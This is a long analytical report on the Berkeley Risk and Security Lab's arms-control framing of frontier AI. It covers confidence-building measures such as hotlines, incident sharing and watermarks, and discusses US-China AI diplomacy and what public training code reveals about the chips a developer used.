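# The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's Arms-Control Approach to Frontier AI

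## The lab and its case for treating AI as an arms-control problem

The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how new technology changes the risk of conflict between states. Andrew Reddie, a scholar of international security, launched it in 2022. Its researchers work on nuclear weapons, cyber operations, military AI and industrial policy. Their approach to AI borrows heavily from work on nuclear weapons. They ask which of the tools that limited the nuclear rivalry between Washington and Moscow might also work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

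### People, money and access

Reddie came to AI from nuclear policy. He teaches at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy. He specialises in experiments and wargames, according to his profile at the UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (*Andrew Reddie*). Wargames are structured exercises in which people play the parties to a conflict and their decisions shape what happens. He also holds non-resident fellowships at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, two of the national laboratories that work on the American nuclear arsenal.

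The lab is part of the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance, which Janet Napolitano, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, founded. The institute's *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists Leah Walker and Ritwik Gupta as staff alongside Reddie. At the time, Gupta was also deputy director for autonomy at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

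The lab's first money came from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. In *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*, the charity announced $1.86 million in seed funding and recommended no more for the time being, though it thought the lab could absorb more. Christian Ruhl, a Founders Pledge researcher, joined the lab's external advisory board. In October 2025 the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (2025) announced a project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, to map American and Chinese AI development and the risks of escalation, but did not say how much money was involved. Reddie was still faculty director in the spring of 2026, when he and Sarah Shoker, a senior research scholar, were presenting the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's podcast, *BRSL Weekly Brief*.

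The lab has access to policymakers, but the available accounts describe more meetings than results. Before it opened, scholars affiliated with it had worked with the State Department's arms-control bureau on the dangers of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear strike. In October 2023 the lab held a workshop on the future of arms control, then a public event with Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary who ran the bureau. The lab's scholars had also collaborated with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research on military AI, and in December 2023 the lab ran two wargaming sessions there to introduce the method to the UN. OpenAI is the lab's documented partner among AI companies, and the two held a workshop in February 2023. All of this information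 comes from the lab's funder and its parent institute, and neither identifies a government or company decision that resulted from the work.

### Three terms from the nuclear age

Arms control is agreed or reciprocal restraint between rivals in developing, possessing or using weapons, with or without a treaty. It differs from disarmament because the parties usually keep their arsenals. New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia to each deploy up to 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying a total of up to 1,550 warheads under the treaty's counting rules.

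A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a less demanding step, usually voluntary, that makes rivals more predictable to each other and lowers the risk of unintended conflict. For example, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It let their leaders quickly ask each other what was going on, and neither side had to give up any missiles.

Verification means checking that a party is doing what it agreed to do, using inspection, sensors, records or public information. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, because the two missiles carried different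 warhead configurations.

### The argument

Reddie made the general case for arms control a year before he founded the lab. In the policy brief *Beyond New START* (also presented by its publisher as *Is Arms Control Over?*), Reddie (2021) argued that states limit their weapons for selfish reasons. An agreement can stop either side from gaining a military advantage that might tempt it to attack, and it gives each side better information about the other's weapons. It also keeps adversaries talking and saves the money an arms race would cost.

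The first premise is that rivals can share an interest even while they compete, above all in avoiding accidents and escalation that neither wants. They can act on that interest without goodwill, provided both governments think they would lose more from an uncontrolled crisis than they could gain by withholding information from each other.

The second premise is historical. When *Wired* asked Reddie in 2023 whether Washington and Beijing could agree on anything about AI weapons, he pointed to "a long history of adversarial cooperation" in reducing risk, but he expected any such agreement to be symbolic and non-binding because the two sides' positions were so far apart. The record has worsened since he wrote the brief. In 2021 he read the five-year extension of New START as a strong signal that arms control still mattered, while leaving open whether anything like it would exist after 2026.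 IGCC's *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?* (2026) recounts the treaty's expiry on February 5, 2026, which ended the last bilateral limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals. The Cold War record still shows that enemies can make such agreements, but it is poor evidence that the agreements last.

The third premise, that modest voluntary steps can come before treaties, follows from Reddie's doubts about treaties for new technology. He thought too many states had a stake in cyber weapons or autonomous systems for a traditional negotiation. He was unsure that governments wanted restraint at all, particularly where a technology also has civilian uses. He also could not see how anyone would verify a limit, since it was unclear what the "numbers and types" of a cyber capability would be. He added that many people who call for arms control on AI struggle to define it, since militaries have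 used some forms of machine learning since the 1960s. He concluded that CBMs or joint declarations of norms might suit these technologies better than the older designs.

The lab's founder never proposed an AI version of the New START treaty. He discussed the same themes in an interview with Zubko (2024). His 2026 podcast episodes have focused more on the news, such as the Pentagon's standoff with Anthropic and OpenAI, than on the theory.

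The history of arms control offers some support for starting small. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) surveyed past attempts to restrain weapons and found that legal status made little difference to success. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while some informal arrangements held. It mattered more whether the parties wanted the restraint, could state it clearly, could comply with it and could check on each other. The survey also found that arms control works best on weapons that are not especially valuable, which is why the world has largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones. That is a problem for anyone hoping to go further with AI, because few governments now think of it as dispensable.

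Recent diplomacy between the United States and China suggests that the lab's first premise holds for a narrow set of dangers, and for political leaders more than for generals. In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a former strategy director at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center recalled that the Pentagon twice asked to discuss AI with the Chinese military, which kept the subject off the agenda both times. Yet in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, took this as evidence of a growing international consensus. After the summit between Donald Trump and Xi, a dialogue on AI risk was again under consideration. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*,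 want it to remain a modest exchange of technical practice that leaves out export controls (legal limits on selling technology abroad). The lab has no documented part in the 2024 agreement or the new dialogue.

### What monitoring gives away

Anything firmer than a declaration runs into a monitoring problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019), argues that monitoring has to show enough to establish compliance without exposing the inspected state to attack, and often no level of access does both. Coe and Vaynman found the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, that states fear cheating, insufficient because a state could always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

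Their model has two states, one of which might arm in secret. Suppose first that it admits no inspectors. In each period the attempt to arm costs it *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the other state still detects it with probability τ. Let *S* be the total value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* what the cheater gains from arming successfully compared with being caught, and δ, a number below 1, the weight that both put on the next period. A deal is possible only if

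δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain minus the cost. The left-hand side is the cheater's expected loss, which is the largest reward the other state could offer for compliance multiplied by the probability that the cheating is detected. λ appears on the left because successful arming is always detected in the model. When spies and satellites make τ high enough, the deal works without inspectors.

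When they do not, the state can admit inspectors and raise τ. But inspectors may also recruit informants, pick out targets or notice weaknesses, so the same access improves the other side's chances in a war. Past some level of access, the monitoring state does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

Coe and Vaynman found the pattern in several places. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspections because they limited battleships, which nobody can build in secret. After the Gulf War, Iraq had nothing to hide but still obstructed weapons inspectors, because it believed the United States would use the access to bring down Saddam Hussein. The INF Treaty is the hopeful case. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms themselves. The second round of talks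 succeeded with a narrower plan that gave inspectors access to one missile factory. A sensor there could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Several researchers are now looking for an AI version of that sensor. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, took as a test case an agreement between Washington and Beijing to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Such runs are fairly visible because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power and cooling. But to confirm a run's size, an inspector will ask about chip inventories, how the chips connect and how heavily the operator uses them. The answers would also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Better analysis software can help inspectors spot a hidden run, but it can also extract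 secrets from innocent records, including those stored years earlier. A state worried about this will hand over less and the other side will ask for more, so a technical improvement may leave the two further from agreement.

Coe and Vaynman suggested ways to ease the trade-off. A third party can do the monitoring, if both sides trust it and neither can penetrate it. Better remote sensing can make inspectors unnecessary. Open societies are also easier to monitor from outside, although this helps less when one of the parties is China. A university lab has no right to inspect anything, so public information is its natural starting point.

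### Where the nuclear analogy strains

The comparison with nuclear technology that most damages the case for AI arms control comes from scholars who take arms control seriously. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classified 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely the technology is spread through armies and economies. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But reactors and enrichment plants are separate from the rest of a country's military and industry, so inspectors can see all of them and learn little else, which is one reason states accepted intrusive inspection under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

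AI does badly on both. Vaynman and Volpe place it with cyber weapons and drones in what they call the "dead zone" of arms control, where almost every attempt at agreement has failed. They recommend that states regulate behaviour rather than capabilities, though the drawback is that a state can then respond to a violation only after the harm is done. Reddie had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier, and their argument supports his preference for CBMs better than his own did.

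Private ownership is a separate difficulty, because companies build frontier AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Fujimoto and Benz warn that firms racing one another may undervalue national interests. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can write rules. An agreement between governments would therefore depend on firms that did not negotiate it, so a research lab that wants CBMs for AI has to involve the companies early. Copying is a harder problem. Unlike a warhead, a trained model can be duplicated by anyone who obtains its files, so, as Daley points out, a monitor who discovers a forbidden training run after the model has been copied is too late to give warning.

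Some critics would drop the nuclear comparison altogether. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. But they are criticizing non-proliferation, which aims to stop a technology from spreading to new actors, and Horowitz himself has proposed confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military AI. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons for the analogy: the stakes are comparable, nuclear history offers the longest record of hostile powers building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already know the concepts. Only the second is a good reason, because the first assumes much of what is in dispute and the third is a matter of convenience.

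Dodge and Hochberg (2026) are more hostile to arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, as Germany did with the Treaty of Versailles. They argue that American courts would hold American firms to the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms ignored it. They also think China would welcome anything that slows the United States, because China is behind. They consider verification close to impossible because a foundation model, trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks, can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They propose instead to deny China and its partners the chips, tools and talent.

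This objection is strong against a treaty that capped AI capabilities. The lab could cite Coe and Vaynman's argument that good monitoring makes trust unnecessary, but there is no good monitoring for AI yet. The lab has a better answer for CBMs such as hotlines, because a state gains little by cheating on a hotline and the United States keeps its full lead if it installs one. That answer is weaker for promises about conduct, such as the 2024 statement on nuclear launches, because neither side can check that the other is keeping its promise, and one side's promise might make the other careless. Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy also has a monitoring problem, since they concede that restricted chips and cloud services still reach Chinese buyers.

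Researchers at Stanford have criticised the analogy on different grounds. They summarise *Today's AI Threat*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article responding to the 2023 open letter that ranked extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war because its harms spread slowly and unpredictably through systems that people depend on, and are already visible in disinformation and political polarisation. They warn that treating AI as a single sudden catastrophe could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

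The lab can accept most of this, because its argument depends on AI creating crises between states, not on AI exploding like a bomb. Daley makes the same distinction when he calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". But this concession considerably narrows the range of problems the lab's approach can address, since arms control has little to offer against harms that no rival government is causing. A hotline between Washington and Beijing, for example, does nothing about domestic disinformation.

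Daley's caveat about incentives still applies, even within that field. Advance warning appeals to two governments if both expect the race to stay close. A government that believes a lead in AI could become permanent has reason to hide what it is doing. Cold War negotiators mostly dealt with an opponent they could not hope to disarm, and they left no settled method for changing such a government's mind.

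## An expert workshop on confidence-building measures for AI

In February 2023 the lab and OpenAI's Geopolitics Team brought together people from AI companies, universities and think tanks to work out which CBMs might suit foundation models. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), published that August, presents the results as a list of practical, mostly modest steps, with the drawbacks of each.

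### Who took part, and why they wanted voluntary measures

The proceedings have 23 named authors. Seven gave Berkeley or the lab as their affiliation and five worked at OpenAI, so more than half came from the two hosts. Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, had two each, and Microsoft had one. The other six came from research organisations such as the Center for a New American Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Shoker and colleagues write that people from government also attended, but no author lists a government affiliation, and some participants chose to stay anonymous. None of the named institutions is Chinese or Russian, and the proceedings do not show that anyone at the workshop could speak for a rival of the United States.

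Participants heard presentations and then split into small groups to design possible measures. The resulting paper records no vote or ranking, so a reader can rarely tell how many people backed a given idea. It describes the ideas as neither exhaustive nor equally feasible. It also covers events after the meeting, including a White House announcement of May 2023, so it is more than the workshop's minutes.

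This kind of evidence is useful for generating options and for catching obstacles that practitioners would spot but academics might miss. But nobody at the workshop tested a measure or compared crises with and without one, so the proceedings are not evidence that any of the measures makes conflict less likely. Ten of the 23 authors also worked for companies that would have to carry out many of the measures, and companies generally find voluntary measures less burdensome than a treaty. That interest doesn't make the preference for voluntary measures wrong, and Reddie had reached much the same view in 2021, before the lab existed.

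The case for voluntary measures rests partly on the technology. UN talks on conventional weapons cover only what the forum recognises as weapons, which excludes a language model that summarises intelligence for a general. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so negotiators would struggle to list forbidden capabilities in advance. The other argument is that voluntary measures are easier to negotiate. They need fewer parties, which saves time and money, and a government that will not stake its full credibility on a treaty may still try something informal. If the informal version works, governments can turn it into formal rules later.

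Shoker and colleagues also see an advantage in how easily governments can modify or discard a CBM. This flexibility helps while negotiators are still experimenting, but in a crisis it may be the main weakness of CBMs, as their best example shows.

### Hotlines and the balloon

In a crisis involving AI, a hotline could correct mistakes about whether a message is genuine and about who, or what, made a decision. In March 2022 a fake video showed Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, and the authors expected that fakes would soon be able to hold a live conversation. If an AI-assisted system fires on a ship, the other side needs to know whether a commander ordered the attack or the software failed. Governments would have to set up the hotline, and the participants thought they could build on existing military hotlines.

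Shoker and colleagues use the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 to show how a machine can make it unclear who is responsible. The USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing 290 civilians. The cruiser's Aegis system first identified the plane as a military aircraft. It later corrected itself, but the crew stuck with the first reading. The commander of a nearby American ship had worked out that the aircraft was civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgment and kept quiet. The incident is a good example of people deferring to a machine, but a weaker argument for a hotline between rivals, because the missing warning would have passed between two ships of the same navy.

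The balloon crisis of February 2023 is a more relevant example. After a Chinese spy balloon travelled across the United States, Lloyd Austin, the US defense secretary, called his Chinese counterparts on an existing hotline built for this sort of emergency. The People's Liberation Army refused to take the call.

Shoker and colleagues pass on two explanations from outside researchers. The first is that the Chinese military regards CBMs and transparency as "disadvantageous" because they make "increasingly brazen behavior" seem normal. On this view, a hotline is a safety net that lets American forces take more risks near China. The second is that American officers learn in their careers to prize avoiding escalation, whereas Chinese officers' first impulse is to avoid blame for a mistake, and nobody wants to report bad news to superiors.

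These explanations call for different remedies. If the first is right, a better hotline will not help, because Beijing objects to the calm it brings. If the second is right, a line between political leaders might work where one between military officers failed, and frequent routine calls might make an urgent one less frightening to answer. American and Soviet leaders used their hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to a later UN study by Puscas (2024), also called *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, which gives the second remedy some support. But two wars and one unanswered call are not much to generalise from, and the proceedings contain no Chinese account of why the call failed.

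Even if both sides answered the hotline, AI would make the conversation harder. A government may not know for hours why its own system acted as it did. It could also blame the software as an excuse, and the other side would have little means of checking. The authors add that a hotline becomes more complicated with three major military powers, because one of them could exploit crisis communication between the other two. They conclude that hotlines may work only between parties that already share some view of the risks, and they hope the other measures on the list will build that view first.

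### Incident reports, system cards and watermarks

Incident sharing means telling others about failures and near misses, as airlines do. It is meant to keep the same fault from recurring elsewhere and to keep a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. The proceedings cite the USS *John S McCain*, where new touchscreen controls and a confused crew contributed to a collision that killed ten sailors. AI companies would have to supply most of the reports about foundation models, and a trusted third party would have to collect them, perhaps one modelled on the emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. Public databases of AI incidents existed by 2023, but they relied mostly on news reports.

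The participants could not settle what counts as an incident. The discovery that a model can design a toxin differs from a spam campaign run with an ordinary model, and an agreement might cover only one of them. They also did not know why a company would report incidents honestly, or how it could do so without exposing trade secrets and users' data. The problem of definition is probably easier to solve. Puscas points out that states agreed on CBMs for outer space without ever defining a space weapon, and that European governments dealing with cyber operations began by exchanging lists of the terms each used.

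Getting states to report honestly is harder. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states are supposed to submit regular forms about their laboratories and disease outbreaks. Puscas found that they do so rarely and inconsistently, mainly because they are unwilling. Some also file wrong information by accident when two ministries fail to coordinate. A rival who compares the form with public sources may then suspect a lie, so voluntary reporting can sometimes reduce trust.

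System cards, much like model cards and transparency reports, are documents in which a developer describes what a model is for, where it fails and what testers found. Companies already publish them, and they could stop a rival from badly overestimating or underestimating a system. For military systems, Shoker and colleagues want the cards to cover the risk that operators will trust the machine too much, so that outsiders can make sense of an accident. They cite a 2021 UN report that described a Turkish-made drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon, after which experts argued over how far the drone had acted alone.

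Outsiders often cannot check a system card's claims. The card may describe a base model, the version before safety training, while the public gets only the finished product. The authors concede that this matters most between adversaries, who may have reasons to exaggerate or hide their capabilities. The authors would pair the cards with joint testing. They also complain that many cards are written in language policymakers find hard to follow and posted on code repositories they seldom visit.

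In a related measure that reveals less, a government could publish its procedures for testing and approving AI systems, or simply name the official who must sign off on a worrying capability. The proceedings leave this out of their headline list, which is a pity, because it is one of the easiest measures to adopt. A rival would learn little about how well a system works, but would have some reason to think that a human being is responsible for it.

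Content provenance deals with forged evidence. A developer attaches to an image or recording a record of which model made it and who edited it later. An industry coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC has written standards for these records, some of which use cryptography. A watermark is a simpler signal hidden in the content itself. Developers would have to add the records and watermarks, but a government could also unilaterally promise to label any AI-generated material it uses in diplomacy.

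Watermarks are easy to defeat. Compressing an image can remove some of them, and paraphrasing can remove them from text. An attacker can also add a watermark to authentic material, which seems the worse problem in a crisis, since it would let a government dismiss real footage of an atrocity as fake. Small developers may lack the money for provenance tools, and larger ones may worry about annoying customers. Shoker and colleagues also admit that states often like technologies that are hard to trace, so they can act against a rival without getting caught. A state that wants to deceive will leave the label off, so labeling mainly helps governments trying to prove they are telling the truth.

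### Joint exercises and shared data

In red teaming, testers try to make a model do something dangerous so that its developer can fix it. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through how they would respond to an imagined emergency. Doing either exercise jointly would help officials learn what the models can do, which they often don't know, and how their counterparts would react. Companies, governments and the exercises' hosts would do the work. The workshop paper suggests adding foundation models to Locked Shields, a cyber exercise that a NATO-affiliated centre runs and that drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. It also suggests that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research could host a red-teaming exercise. These exercises are for training and diplomacy, unlike the lab's experimental wargames, which are for research.

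Such exercises work best between countries that already trust each other. Locked Shields mostly brings together allies and partners, and the proceedings acknowledge that where trust is low, "even simulation exercises can be difficult to organize". Yet the proceedings rely partly on these exercises to prepare rivals to use a hotline. Apart from suggesting unofficial meetings of experts, they do not explain how two governments that cannot agree on an exercise would become ready to use one.

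Under the last measure, AI companies would share the data they use to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, along with tests of whether the refusals hold. This is meant to keep a terrorist turned away by a careful company from going to a careless one. Small companies would gain most, because they cannot afford large teams of outside experts. American export rules restrict some information about weapons, so many companies test only with material that the rules do not cover. Refusals also protect only against dangers that someone has already thought of. The participants considered offering shared data as a reward for countries that accept monitoring, but noted that the United States and China already have plenty of data.

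### Sharing safety research without sharing capability

Much of this depends on an early claim by Shoker and colleagues that safety and performance are separate lines of research. For example, the ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, while refusing to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure. The separation is worrying because performance can improve quickly without any progress on safety. But Shoker and colleagues also see a "silver-lining" in it, since rivals could work together on safety without sharing the research that makes their models powerful. As evidence, they note that commercial labs already give away evaluations and provenance tools.

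The claim is plainly right for some measures. Nobody learns how to train a better model from a standard for labelling images or from the name of the official who approves a weapon.

It is weaker for red teaming, which the proceedings describe as often a matter of "capability discovery". A tester who finds that a model can help to design a toxin has learned something about its power, whatever the purpose of the test. Refusal data has a similar problem. A good collection of questions about chemical weapons shows what its compilers consider dangerous, and a developer with bad intentions could use it to train a model to answer them. The proceedings mention a case of harmful retraining, in which somebody retrained an open model on posts from the message board 4chan. Some safety methods also improve performance directly. The proceedings credit training on human feedback with making public models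 safer, but the same training made ChatGPT much more useful.

Governments also have to protect information about their systems' weaknesses. If an army reveals that its model fails in unusual conditions, an enemy may learn how to defeat that army. The trade-off between monitoring and security that Coe and Vaynman described therefore applies to safety information as much as to any other kind. The openness of commercial labs is poor evidence of what governments would share, since a firm that publishes a test risks at most embarrassment and some lost business. The distinction between safety and capability still helps in choosing where to begin, with labelling standards and approval procedures coming well before detailed test results.

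A month after the proceedings came out, Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) published a summary, also titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that every measure still needed a roadmap, with a timetable, a division of labour between companies and governments, and named staff with the authority to run it.

### What governments did next

Some official activity on the same subjects began too early for the proceedings to have caused it. The US State Department issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement of principles, in February 2023. Shoker and colleagues treat it as an existing commitment to which governments could add the new measures. More than fifty countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not, so it did more to align countries friendly to the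 United States than to reassure US rivals.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research came closer to testing the idea on governments. In May 2024 it held a closed workshop for delegates from every UN regional group and asked them to score possible measures from 1 to 4 for both political acceptability and likely impact. Puscas reported the average scores, some of which are below.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
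|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Military talks about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for especially risky uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

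The delegates' favourite measure was one that each state can take alone. They also liked dialogue between states, including between their militaries, but were unenthusiastic about new institutions, partly because they feared duplicating existing ones. This fits the Berkeley preference for small, informal steps. However, the survey did not ask about hotlines or watermarks, and Puscas names no countries, so readers cannot tell whether the United States or China took part. The scores reflect diplomats' opinions about what would work, though these diplomats were closer to the decision than the Berkeley participants were.

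The study is not evidence of the lab's influence either, because Puscas does not cite the 2023 proceedings. Shoker and colleagues do cite a framing paper that she wrote for the institute in 2022.

Incident reporting has become law in parts of the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require them to do so within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers, a trade publication. The legal requirement answers the workshop's question about why a company would report at all. But the reports go to state authorities, so the Chinese military would learn nothing from them unless American officials passed them on, and a military crisis could be over well within 15 days. The laws' resemblance to the workshop's proposal isn't evidence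 that legislators borrowed from it, because other industries had reported accidents for decades.

The closest match to the workshop's first recommendation came in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and late on September 25 the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed both in *Urgent* (2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua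 called it AI.

Neither account credits the Berkeley workshop, and the idea of a hotline was already familiar from the Cold War. The agreement does show that the two governments consider such a channel worth having, which was far from obvious after the balloon incident. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, which is where the 2023 call failed.

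They have not, at least in public, settled the details that the workshop flagged. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, the next round of talks was still due as of November 17, and officials had not explained who would staff the line or what would follow an alert. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) states the remaining task in its title. It is a commentary on the summit by three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, which also had an author on the 2023 proceedings.

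## What public code and data can reveal about AI development

Unlike a hotline, a limit on training AI models would need inspectors. If Washington and Beijing agreed to test every very large model for its usefulness to bioweapon makers before releasing it, each would want to know whether the other's developers had run the tests, and on the same model they released. The Berkeley lab has studied how much an outsider can learn from the code and data that developers put online.

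### What an inspector would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the American policy institute RAND and elsewhere, divides verification into four checks. An inspector first confirms that a developer made its model in the way it declared, and then that the model has the properties the agreement requires, such as a passing score on a safety test. To detect undeclared work, the inspector must also account for everything that known data centres have been doing and establish that the country has no hidden ones. A cheat would exploit the weakest check, so close monitoring of declared sites achieves little if a secret site can escape notice.

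Most proposals start with the chips because, of the three main ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and computing hardware), only the hardware is a physical object that inspectors can find and control, as an Oxford-led team, Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains in *Verification for International AI Governance*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a cap on training computation as a substitute for a better rule, which researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write.

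### Why the lab distrusts measures of size

The lab argues that computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) examined rules that identify risky models by their number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) or by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act set its at 10²⁵. By one estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. The Berkeley team found no technical basis for either number.

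The paper's numbers come from results that other researchers had already published, rather than from the promised experiments. On RefCOCO, a test in which a model picks out objects in images, UniLSeg scored 81.7 with 170 million parameters, while Google's PaliGemma scored 73.4 with 3 billion, about 18 times as many. On another image test, researchers raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.4% in under a year while cutting computation by 42%, from 17.6 billion operations to 10.2 billion.

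Neither result is a strong objection to a rule about frontier AI. UniLSeg is a specialist model and PaliGemma is a general-purpose one, and lawmakers wrote the thresholds with general-purpose models in mind. The 17.6 billion operations in the second result must be the computation needed to process a single image, since training even a small model takes vastly more. The figure is evidence that models now take less computation to run, but a limit on training applies to the computation used to train them.

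The argument about data is better. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons, while a much smaller one trained on the right material might do so quite well. They suspect that a model needs a certain size to become fluent in a subject, and that beyond that size, better data improves its accuracy more than extra parameters do. They would therefore have developers filter dangerous material out of training sets and document where the rest came from. Existing laws on classified information and personal data would cover some of this.

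This is sensible advice for a government regulating its own companies, but it is a worse basis for an agreement with a rival than counting chips, because a dataset fits on a few disks and anyone can copy it. The paper also describes a problem with its own remedy. Through what it calls "derivation," a model can combine harmless facts into a dangerous one, so an inspector reading the training data might not know what to look for. The paper's warning about fixed limits on computation still applies to a treaty. Training methods improve, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year unless the parties kept lowering it.

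### Reading Tencent's code

In November 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a language model that anyone could download, along with its training code. At the time, American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips, such as the A100 and H100, out of China but allowed the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) asked whether someone could identify the chips Tencent had used if the company had never mentioned them. They went through the code and ruled out one group of chips at a time.

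The team began with the software that lets many chips work together. Tencent's training script calls a communication library that Nvidia wrote for its own products, which rules out AMD, the only other supplier they considered important enough to include.

The script also uses the bfloat16 number format, which takes half the memory of the standard format and lets a chip calculate faster. Nvidia's chips have supported bfloat16 only since the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, so its use rules out older Nvidia chips.

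The third clue is in the networking settings, where Tencent switched on a feature that lets chips in different machines exchange data without passing it through each machine's central processor. Nvidia offers the feature only on data-centre chips, which excludes the gaming cards that many university labs use. Nvidia imposes at least part of this restriction through software rather than in the chip itself, so the clue is weaker than a physical difference would be. But the script also sets up eight chips per machine and network links common in data centres, which also suggests data-centre chips.

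The remaining candidates include the A100, the H100 and the H20, and the team found no feature in the code that would distinguish them. The distinction matters because the A100 and H100 were restricted, while the H20 was legal. The team learned that Tencent used H20s from the notes Tencent released with the code.

The evidence that Tencent used restricted chips also comes from the company and its researchers. The notes for HunyuanDiT, an image generator, mention the A100, and a paper on a model that generates video games lists eight H100s. Chinese firms have obtained such chips in several ways, some of them legal, so an A100 in a Tencent data centre does not prove that anyone broke the rules.

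HunyuanDiT also allows a partial check on the method. Its notes mention a second chip, the V100, which is older than Ampere. The code specifies bfloat16, so an analyst who had only the code would have ruled out the V100. A published script can show what hardware its developers had in mind without showing all the hardware they used.

### What a developer can hide

All of this depends on Tencent's openness. A company that wanted to conceal its chips could publish the finished model without the training code, or remove the networking settings from the code before releasing it. It could also publish a script that it never ran, since nothing in the files shows that they were used in training. An analyst reading public code sees only what the developer chose to release, whereas the INF Treaty's sensor measured every missile that left a Soviet factory.

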